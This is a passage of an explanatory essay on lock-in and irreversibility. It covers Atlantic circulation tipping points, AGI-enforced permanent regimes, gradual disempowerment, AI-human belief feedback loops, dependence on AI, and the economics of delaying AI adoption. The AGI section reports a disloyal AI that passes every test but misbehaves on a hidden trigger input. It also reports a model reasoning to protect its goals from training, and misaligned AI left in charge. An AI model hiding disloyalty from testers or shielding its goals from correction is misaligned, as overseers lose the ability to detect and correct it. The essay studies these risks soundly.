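Warming is less certain to produce the same trap. The Utrecht team extended its emissions scenarios to 2500, holding greenhouse gases at their 2100 levels. In the low-emissions scenario, the AMOC weakened and then recovered. In the intermediate and high scenarios, it was very weak from 2200 to 2500. It might have recovered later, since other models have a strong AMOC in very warm climates, so the team calls this a collapse and avoids the term "tipping point".

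Whether such a collapse is irreversible depends on the time horizon, as it does for a felled forest. A very weak AMOC that lasted three centuries would be permanent for anyone alive when it began, but it might be temporary on a scale of several thousand years. Lenton and colleagues warn that a collapse would bring severe winters to north-west Europe and undermine food and water supplies worldwide.

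### Early-warning signals

A system close to a fold recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the fold model, a small disturbance fades at a rate of 3x² − 1. With no outside pressure, x is −1 and the rate is 2. The rate falls to about 0.86 at a pressure of 0.3 and to 0.19 at 0.38, just short of the threshold. Recovery then takes about ten times as long as it does with no outside pressure. Random disturbances also accumulate because they fade more slowly, so the system's variance grows about tenfold too.

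Researchers can look for slower recovery and rising variance in past records without knowing where the threshold is. Several teams have reported such signals for the AMOC and the Amazon. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used them to estimate that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continued on their present course.

Predicting when a system will collapse is much harder than detecting that it is losing stability. Suppose an index of stability has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8 in a hundred years and the system tips when the index reaches zero. At that rate, it will tip in another 400 years. But if the true fall could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the remaining time could be from about 230 to 900 years. AMOC records are poor enough to cause errors of this kind, because direct measurements began only in this century and earlier estimates rely on indirect evidence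 such as sea-surface temperature. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues showed in 2024 that different data and assumptions gave dates for an AMOC collapse from 2050 to beyond the year 8000.

The calculation also assumes that the pressure on the system will keep growing as before. In an overshoot the pressure later falls, so a forecast made while it is still rising may predict a collapse that never happens. Early-warning signals can fail altogether in systems far from equilibrium, such as the ice sheets, which are still responding to warming from decades ago. A common indicator for the AMOC, the fresh water it carries across the latitude of South Africa's southern coast, has the same weakness, and van Westen and colleagues advise against using it while the climate is changing quickly.

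No method can yet show that a system has crossed its threshold before it starts to tip. Early warning signals are therefore more useful for detecting that a system is losing stability than for judging how long people can safely wait.

### From single thresholds to a hothouse

In February 2026, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues argued in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* that several tipping elements could together commit the planet to much higher temperatures. They distinguish a hothouse state, an extremely hot world with seas many metres higher, from a hothouse trajectory, a path towards that state that continues even if people later cut their emissions. On the probability-based definition, entering such a trajectory would be a lock-in long before the world reached the hothouse state.

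Their main example begins with melting ice in the Arctic and Greenland. With less ice, the Earth reflects less sunlight and warms more, while the meltwater weakens the AMOC. A weaker AMOC shifts the tropical rains and dries parts of the Amazon, where the forest dies back and releases carbon that adds to the warming. Ripple and his co-authors note that in most known interactions between tipping elements, one makes the other less stable. They also cite modelling in which a temporary overshoot raises the risk of tipping by up to 72 per cent in relative terms, so a risk of 10 per cent could become about 17 per cent.

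A chain of tipping elements need not cause runaway warming. Without feedbacks, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. If each degree of warming causes a further 0.6°C, which causes a further 0.36°C, and so on, the total is 1.2/(1 − 0.6) = 3°C, which is within the usual range of estimates. Ripple and colleagues cite a long-run figure of about 8°C, which includes slow changes in ice and vegetation. That would require each degree to cause a further 0.85°C. Warming would continue without limit only if each degree caused at least one more degree.

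The hothouse argument requires less than this, since a finite amount of extra warming could still be disastrous. But the elements in the example may not produce much warming. According to Ritchie and colleagues, losing the large ice sheets would raise the global temperature by up to 0.2°C and dieback of the Amazon would raise it by another 0.2°C, but a collapse of the AMOC would lower it by about 0.5°C. On those figures, the whole chain would leave the global average slightly cooler. It would still flood coasts, ruin harvests and destroy the forest, but it would not by itself create a hothouse. Other feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and thawing permafrost, could change the total, which remains uncertain.

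Ripple and colleagues' commentary does not simulate a hothouse trajectory. They say science has no precise answer to whether the world is at risk of entering one, and they treat this uncertainty as a reason for immediate precaution. Individual tipping elements are much better established than a threshold for the climate as a whole. The case for cutting emissions quickly does not depend on such a threshold, because losing the reefs or an ice sheet would be reason enough.

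### Does the concept mislead?

Some climate scientists think talk of tipping points does more harm than good. Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that the term covers too many different processes and conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. They also worried that it encourages people to confuse policy targets with properties of nature. The 1.5°C target, for example, is a political agreement and doesn't mark a physical threshold between safe and hopeless levels of warming.

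Permafrost supports their case. The table gives it a threshold of 1.5°C, but Ritchie and colleagues themselves conclude that it is probably not a tipping element on a global scale. The ground can collapse suddenly in some places, but across the Arctic the thaw grows with every increment of warming. Mountain glaciers also tend to shrink roughly in proportion to warming. Giving either a single threshold could lead people to think that warming below it does little damage.

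Focusing on collapse can also distract from harm that is already happening. The oceanographer María Paz Chidichimo told Live Science, for *'Nations need to prepare now'*, that changes in the AMOC are already affecting societies and that countries should prepare now. A planner in a coastal city may find a good estimate of weakening over the next thirty years more useful than the odds of a collapse in 2150.

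For other tipping elements, thresholds change the advice. If ice sheets melted in proportion to temperature, settling at 1.5°C would be a reasonable compromise between the expense of further cooling and the damage from higher seas. If they have a threshold below 1.5°C, settling there would eventually mean losing them, so a generation that can cool the planet further has a strong reason to do it. The concept of a tipping point is most useful for systems with a known self-reinforcing feedback, such as the reflective and elevation effects of ice, and least useful when applied to every large change in the climate.

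### What to measure

More measurements of the AMOC's strength alone are unlikely to settle whether it could collapse, because ordinary weakening and the start of a collapse can look alike for decades. The Utrecht team recommends watching the exchange of heat and fresh water at the ocean's surface between 40 and 65 degrees north. This exchange normally makes the water there denser, but in their model a collapse begins when it starts to make the water lighter. A sustained change like this in the real ocean would be strong evidence that a collapse had begun, and fresh water building up in the top kilometre would be further evidence.

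Baker and colleagues call for better estimates of the circulation in the Southern Ocean and the Indo-Pacific. If much more water can sink in the Pacific than their models suggest, their main reason for expecting the AMOC to survive would be weaker. Longer records from both sides of the Atlantic would show whether the strengthening in the east still offsets the decline in the west.

Modellers could resolve part of the dispute without waiting to see what the ocean does. Models given the same emissions scenario can produce quite different changes at the sea surface, and it is hard to tell whether the disagreement comes from how they simulate currents or how they simulate weather. The TIPMIP project is applying the same disturbances to many models to separate these causes. The Utrecht team also wants very slow simulations that vary both greenhouse gases and fresh water, which would show whether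 warming alone can push the AMOC past a fold. These simulations cover thousands of years and take a lot of computing time.

The ice sheets need a different test. They can spend centuries above a threshold before they tip, so people could in principle discover that the threshold had been crossed while there was still time to cool the planet. Ritchie and colleagues say researchers still have to develop a method for detecting this.

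## Would advanced AI make political and moral lock-in last?

The claim that a government run by AGI could last for millions of years rests on argument, because no such government exists to observe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set out the argument in their paper for Forethought. They go through the causes that ended past regimes and ask whether AGI could remove each one. Other researchers doubt that lock-in needs a regime, and describe how people might lose control of their future, or of their own beliefs, without anyone planning it.

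### What has ended regimes so far

| Cause | Example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and succession | New leaders changed the course of communist Russia and China | AI does not age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A dominant power could control new inventions, or none might be left to make |
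| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI could replace soldiers and officials |

Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would remove that comparison too.

Removing only one of the causes that end regimes may not make them last much longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If each of the four causes had a 1 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime would last about 25 years on average. Removing three of the causes would extend that to about 100 years. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, the regime would have to keep its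 total risk down to about one in 1.4 million a year. AGI would therefore have to remove nearly all the risk from every cause, including any that the table omits.

### Storing values

A founder who wants to control the distant future must first leave a record of what they want, and writing is a poor way to do this. For example, the people who wrote the Bible did not record enough of their views to settle moral problems created by new technology, and nobody can ask them now.

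With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind, such as a detailed simulation of a founder's brain or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about what they meant and how their rules applied to difficult cases. Centuries later, officials could start up the mind and ask it about a new problem.

Digital copies can also last far longer than paper. Suppose each copy of one bit, a single 0 or 1, has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, and machines reset all the copies to the majority value every year. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in two billion years with 11. More efficient methods achieve the same reliability with less storage.

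This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hits a computer damages every bit at once. The institution would therefore also keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

### Checking for drift

Perfect storage does not guarantee stable behaviour. An AI system that helps run a government has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its goals. Human values seem to be closely connected to habits and intuitions, so new experiences can shift them, and the same might be true of AGI.

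Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the institution compare experienced systems with unchanged ones. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind and give each a different summary of the situation, with the arguments in a different order. If the copies disagreed, their answers would depend on the briefing as well as on the founders' values. MacAskill compares consulting such copies to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

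AI systems that do routine work could return often to a tested state. A system that does engineering needs longer experience, so each new design would need approval from copies that know less about the subject and have had less chance to drift. Testers could also simulate crises to see how a system behaves, and examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

A majority vote among copies protects well against random drift. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting, the chance that a majority drifts is only about 0.03 per cent. But a vote is useless if one argument persuades every copy that hears it. The institution could respond by keeping its systems away from that argument, or by stopping all philosophical inquiry. It could even halt technological progress so that no unfamiliar problems arose. A society that stagnated like this might last for millions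 of years, but it might never learn to leave Earth, where the Sun will end all complex life in one to two billion years.

### Holding off rivals and disasters

The authors then imagine a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power and as many loyal AI systems as it needs. A general strike could not hurt it, because AI would do all the essential work. Rebels would struggle to organise, because the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person.

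In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that the authors think is similar to or greater than a human brain's. Using that much computing power to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy produced. A hundredfold fall in price would cut this to $7 trillion a year, and would take between 8 and 26 years at the historical rates the authors cite, which range from sixfold to 300-fold a decade.

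They suspect that a dominant institution would need much less surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space. It might have little reason to censor ideas, since discontented citizens could not threaten it. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a single successful attack might do more damage where power is centralised.

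Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Ord estimates that they have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying civilisation in a century. At that rate, even a civilisation as vulnerable as today's would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving them for a million years. A civilisation run by AI could do better, because it would not need crops and could use nuclear power if dust blocked the sunlight. An alien civilisation might be able to overthrow it, but the authors think first contact is probably billions of years away.

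They think the arguments about storage and resisting disruption are solid. They are less sure that anyone could give AI the intended values and prevent all drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every possible source of change. They are most confident about stability in a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

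All these judgements are about what is feasible. The paper does not estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution, and it accepts that almost nobody might want one whose goals they could never change.

### Long-lived rulers and designed successors

In his own essay for Forethought, MacAskill adds ways for values to last, not all of which require a single institution. One is for a ruler to avoid death. He imagines Stalin copying his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, so that no successor could change course.

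Advanced AI could also make lock-in last by letting people design the next generation. People already influence their children's values, but after AGI most new minds would probably be artificial, and their makers could choose what those minds wanted. A dictator might not need surveillance if the population had been designed to approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, designed successors could slow moral change. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that made its successors agree with it could end that progress while believing it was protecting what was right.

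People might also alter their own psychology. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence, and party members might prove their loyalty by giving up the ability to change their minds. Some of these changes would remove any wish to reverse them. For example, someone could make themselves want to obey a religious teacher and want to keep that desire.

Space settlement could lock in the distribution of power. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could launch small craft towards every star system in the Milky Way and towards other galaxies. If star systems proved easy to defend, the way people first divided them up could matter indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until someone invented a better way to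 attack. For the first division of space to last, defenders would have to keep their advantage until no important weapons remained to be invented.

Three of these routes, designing successors, altering oneself and enforcing a constitution with AI, require the ability to set a mind's values precisely, so all three fail if that proves impossible. Lock-in through a long-lived human ruler would depend less on this ability, but a person who lives for a thousand years might change their mind many times.

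### Where the argument could fail

Nobody has solved the alignment problem, the task of giving AI systems the intended goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could ban rival systems, which would give it time for slow and expensive checks.

But an actor has to become dominant before it can safely take its time. In a race, the winner may be whoever checked their AI least. That AI could then serve goals that nobody intended. This would defeat the winner's plan without preventing lock-in, since the authors expect that failed alignment would probably leave misaligned AI in charge.

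Testing might not expose a disloyal system, because it could behave well in every test and misbehave only on an input that the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. To catch it, they would have to understand its internal computations. The authors think it more likely than not that an institution could do this if it selected its AI for transparency and was willing to pay for the analysis.

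There is little direct evidence on whether trained values last. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that one language model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its behaviour in training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. This tendency might make good values more durable, but it could also protect bad ones from correction. The finding does not show that any values would survive years of learning.

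Researchers could test AI systems for drift faster than historians can study institutions, because they can copy the systems. If a million copies each worked for a year and none drifted, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit would put the risk at no more than three in a million a year. But the copies share a design, so one flaw could affect them all. A one-year trial also cannot reveal drift that takes ten years to begin. More convincing evidence would come from systems that learned continuously for years while independent teams compared them with their original versions.

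Checking an AI system against an unchanged copy of itself requires telling a change of values from a change of beliefs. Suppose a system told to "preserve democracy" learns that voters now rely on AI advisers and concludes that elections no longer express what people want. The unchanged copy might regard this conclusion as disloyal, although the experienced system may simply understand the facts better. The check works only if the copy can learn enough to judge the case without changing in the same way.

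The argument also relies on one power becoming dominant. MacAskill expects this because progress might become so fast that a small lead would be decisive. A country six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capabilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. The lead would be smaller if rivals could copy the leader's methods or steal its models. Without a dominant power, competition of the kind Robin Hanson describes could keep societies changing, unless binding treaties or strong defences froze the balance of power between them.

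### Losing influence without a ruler

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system seized power. They argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because of voting and consumer choice, but perhaps more because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI took over that work, this safeguard would disappear.

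A government needs taxpayers, for example. If taxes on workers provide 80 per cent of its revenue, a strike by half of them cuts its income by 40 per cent. If those taxes provide only 10 per cent, the same strike cuts its income by 5 per cent. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a government in the second position to states that live off oil revenue and need less cooperation from their citizens. Governments have also depended on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, while automated forces might not refuse.

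Firms that insist on human decisions could lose business to firms that leave decisions to AI. People might still grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, an outcome called relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities. Culture could also change, because harmful ideologies have always needed living human followers, which limited how many of them an ideology could destroy, and ideas that spread among AI systems would not have that limit.

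Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. A state could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income to replace lost wages. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their work or taxes.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the people in this scenario are implausibly passive. The scenario's feedbacks all make the problem worse. Workers have often resisted new machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

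These examples are good evidence that people will resist, but weaker evidence that they will succeed. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who do not.

How quickly that happens depends on how much economic growth a country gives up by resisting. Suppose a country that keeps people in charge grows by 3 per cent a year. If its neighbour grows by 5 per cent, the neighbour's economy will become 2.6 times larger relative to its own over fifty years. If the neighbour grows by 10 per cent, it will become 27 times larger. The country could probably defend its independence in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

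Kulveit and his co-authors propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its share of major corporate decisions, and how much popular content it creates. These figures would show whether human participation was falling, but not whether people could restore it. To find that out, researchers would need to study cases in which a government or company took decisions back from AI. If such reversals became steadily harder, or stopped happening although people wanted them, the case for lock-in would be much stronger.

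### When models and people learn from each other

Developers train chatbots partly on what people say and prefer, and people then learn from the chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop can entrench false beliefs in a population. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements and shares a belief with the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own opinions twice.

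Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Each round trip multiplies the influence of an old opinion by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this value is below 1, the influence of old opinions fades and new measurements eventually correct everybody. Above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. In simulations, run 15 times at each of several settings, the group's beliefs converged towards the truth at 0.9, but at 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

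The result depends heavily on how trust changes with the size of the group. If the AI gave each of 100 people a weight of only 0.01, the threshold would be λ₂ = 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and his co-authors acknowledge that people usually give each opinion less weight in a larger group. In the model, if people became sceptical enough to bring the product below 1, the old echo would fade and new evidence would correct the error. The false belief is therefore locked in only while the trust lasts, though people who feel certain may see no reason to trust the AI less.

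The team also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held a view on a question from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that was given everyone's views. On all four questions, the group ended up near one extreme. This shows that the loop can operate in ordinary language, but copies of one language model may converge more readily than people do.

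The researchers analysed 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what people wrote. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates for which they had data. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

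Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks which concepts people mention, not whether they agree. If everyone asked about the same election, variety would fall even if their opinions were moving apart. A randomised experiment would be more informative, and they suggest using a browser extension that changes chatbot answers for some users. To test for lock-in, researchers would also have to restore the normal answers and see whether people's views recovered.

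Personal assistants could slow moral change in a different way. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model assistants that learn their users' values and, through constant use, pull users back towards the values they held earlier. Circumstances meanwhile push people towards new values. If circumstances change at a steady speed, and people do not influence one another, the equations imply that the assistant makes people's values lag further behind by a factor of

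1 + α/λ,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user. If both are 0.4, the lag doubles. If the assistant updates at only 0.01, the lag is 41 times as long.

A long lag differs from lock-in. If circumstances stop changing, users eventually catch up as long as the assistant updates at all. An assistant that never updates keeps them from fully adjusting. With its pull at 0.4 and the pull of circumstances at 0.1, users make only a fifth of the adjustment, however long they wait. This supports the authors' warning about alignment to fixed values. But the model assumes that the best values are those that suit current conditions, and the authors admit that resisting a social trend is sometimes morally necessary.

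AI can also loosen fixed beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello and his co-authors in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average. The effect lasted at least two months. Whether AI makes opinions more rigid may therefore depend on what it is designed to do.

### Depending on AI

People could also become unable to manage without AI. *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that heavy reliance on AI erodes human skills. A service failure or an international conflict could then leave individuals, companies or whole countries unable to do things they once did without AI. The paper's detailed scenarios can show how such a failure might spread but not how likely it is.

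How hard it is to recover lost skills depends on how much knowledge survives. If programmers stop writing code by hand, a company might retrain its staff in months while experienced programmers are still working, but it might take years once the last people who understood a system have retired. Researchers could measure the loss and recovery of skills by having regular AI users work without it at intervals and recording how far their performance fell and how quickly it recovered.

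In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) explains why people might stop checking AI's work even though they would all be better off if everyone checked it. Suppose two colleagues each gain 3 if both check and 2 if neither does. If only one checks, the careless one gains 4 by working faster and the careful one gains 1. Each does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

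Hila combines this with Arthur's model of competing technologies, but lets the quality of AI-assisted work fall as more people rely on it. Suppose the work is worth 10 to the first user. Each additional user lowers its quality by 0.04 but adds 0.06 to the payoff because working the same way as others is useful. After 100 more people join, quality has fallen to 6 but the payoff has risen to 12, so people have more reason to join even though the work is worse. If each user lowered quality by 0.08 instead, the payoff would fall to 8 and some people might leave.

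Delegation therefore won't necessarily win. Hila describes two better outcomes. In one, a minority keeps checking AI's work, and in the other, institutions require people to document their sources and how they used AI. The model's payoffs aren't based on data, and colleagues who work together for years can reward care and punish carelessness. Evidence that careful workers lose pay or promotions, even after counting the cost of their colleagues' errors, would support the pessimistic version.

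American companies' use of Chinese AI is a current example of dependence. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which users can download, modify and run on their own computers. Their seven-month investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen warned that removing the models later would take years, The Record reported.

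Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about security risks and worries more that American developers cannot compete on price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the unit of text AI companies charge for. In August, 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

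If an American developer offered an equally good model at the same price, a company would still have to adapt its software and test the replacement. Those expenses are switching costs, whereas a low price is only a reason to choose a model. Companies that run downloaded models also have some protection, since the supplier cannot switch off their copies, but they might still depend on the supplier for better versions.

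Cursor may show how hard it is to stop using Chinese models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor's developer built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, is developing its own Grok models, so Cursor may find it easier to switch than a company with no alternative. If it switches within a few months and its product stays as good, the chairmen's warning will look exaggerated. The warning will look much stronger if companies that want to switch are still using Chinese models years later, despite having affordable substitutes.

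## Does waiting teach more than going ahead?

The option-value argument for delay assumes that useful knowledge will arrive before anyone takes the irreversible step. If the harm appears only once a technology is in use, a government that waits gives up the benefits and learns nothing about the harm.

In the earlier deploy-or-wait example, the technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A safe technology yields 30 if deployed now or 20 after a delay, while the loss from an unsafe one depends on how soon people can withdraw it.

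| Loss if unsafe | Deploy now | Wait, if tests reveal the truth | Wait, if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 16 | 14 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

In the last column, the government knows no more after the delay than before it, so it either deploys late at the original odds or gives up. If tests work, waiting is better whenever the loss exceeds 40. If the government can learn only from use, deploying now is better in every row, and up to a loss of 120. Economists who model AI adoption disagree mainly about where the knowledge comes from.

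### Learning that comes with time

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, an event they call a disaster. Some sectors already using it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

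In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage in each would be one to five times the sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4 per cent. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology, assuming no disaster occurs.

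| Years | Remaining chance of a disaster | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain outweighs the remaining risk of being stuck with the damage. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt it first, and others follow as the risk falls. Adoption speeds up because the damage a planner can tolerate is roughly inversely proportional to the remaining chance of a disaster. A fall in that chance from 20 to 18 per cent raises the tolerable damage by about a ninth, but a fall from 4 to 2 per cent doubles it.

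Faster growth justifies slightly more adoption in the early years, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. After that, it justifies slower adoption, and full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of about 40. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth increases the harm in any sector that cannot switch back. Delay also sacrifices a smaller share of the benefits, because more of them lie in the distant future. Delaying adoption everywhere by ten years forfeits about 13 per cent of the discounted value of the new technology's output at the lower growth rate, but only 2 per cent at the higher one. The result holds only if the damage from a disaster is larger than the technology's benefits.

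It also depends on people learning at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mainly for simplicity, and they accept that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk.

Learning is also slow in their illustration. Six months without a disaster would lower the chance of one from 20 to 19.6 per cent, and halving it would take 16 years. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. To be worthwhile, such a short pause would have to produce knowledge much faster, for example through the shared safety protocols that the letter proposed.

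### Learning that comes from use

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn of harm. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning". In his own model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

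Suppose an AI system brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 35 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 30 a year. On average it loses 0.5 a year, so nobody should adopt it if using it teaches them nothing. Suppose instead that a year of full use reveals whether it is harmful, and that people can then withdraw it. They lose 0.5 on average in the first year but have a 65 per cent chance of gaining 10 in the second, so adoption is worth 6 on average over the two years.

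If people cannot withdraw the system, adopting it fully loses 1 on average over the two years. Adopting it at half scale can still make sense, even though that half is permanent. The first year loses 0.25 on average. There is a 17.5 per cent chance that people discover harm and remain stuck with half the system, which loses 10 in the second year. Otherwise they expand to full scale, with an overall chance of 65 per cent of gaining 10 and 17.5 per cent of losing 20. The expected total is −0.25 − 1.75 + 6.5 − 3.5 = 1, which is better than never starting.

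Irreversibility has the opposite effect on optimists. If the chance of harm is only 25 per cent, people who cannot learn from using the system should adopt it fully at once. If they can learn from using it but cannot withdraw, they do best to start at three-quarters of full scale.

Gans's argument is strongest for harms that laboratory tests miss. These tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

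The argument for going ahead is weaker when harm takes years to appear. Gans himself warns that by the time people discover a problem, the dominant design may be so far ahead that they cannot switch to a safer one. He cites research on nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the early choice of reactors. As in Arthur's market, each new user provides information but also makes the technology harder to withdraw. Going ahead is a good way to learn only if people discover the harm before they come to depend on the technology.

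### Testing on a few before releasing to all

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a middle course for risky AI systems. A regulator would first limit a system to a small number of users, then use the results to approve a general release or order its withdrawal. Systems whose expected benefits already exceed their expected harm could be released to everyone immediately.

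A larger test is more likely to reveal the risks, but it exposes more people to them. Suppose a test on 100,000 users would certainly reveal the risk and a test on 25,000 would have a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. If the information is worth 100,000 times the expected net harm from adding one user, the paper's formula gives an ideal test size of 25,000. A developer who counted only half of that harm would choose to test on all 100,000.

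Taxes do not solve this problem well. If the government taxes actual damage, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. If it taxes expected damage, it has to adjust the tax for what the developer believes, and developers can cut their bill by pretending to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

Britain's financial regulator introduced a similar scheme for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who believes the only way to address AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn". A limited release is one way to learn from a product in use without exposing everybody to its risks.

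If the first release cannot be reversed, their policy is simply to allow the system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbid it otherwise. But a small test can be reversible even when a general release is not. A developer could first let a few thousand people use a model on its own servers, where it can cut off access, and publish the weights only later, because nobody can recall them once others have copied them. Such a test would still miss any harm that appears only when most of the population uses the model.

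### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

In the earlier forest example, the prospect of learning favoured caution, but for emissions it can favour either more or less caution. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a general test for whether the prospect of learning should make people more careful today. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming fails both of his sufficient conditions, so his results cannot be used to determine which effect learning has. Charles Kolstad had found a similar difficulty a year earlier.

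Gilotte and de Lara (2005), in *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information*, gave a more general condition that connects many of the earlier results. As de Lara restates it, expecting to learn more later is a reason to take a smaller first step if larger steps make that later information less valuable.

For example, suppose that without any learning, low emissions today are worth 10 and high emissions 8. After low emissions, later information is worth only 1, because modest cuts will be enough whatever scientists find. After high emissions it is worth 4, because people need to know whether to make drastic cuts. The totals are 11 and 12, so the prospect of learning makes high emissions the better choice. Under lock-in, however, high emissions would leave people unable to act on bad news, so later information would be worth nothing and low emissions would win by 11 to 8.

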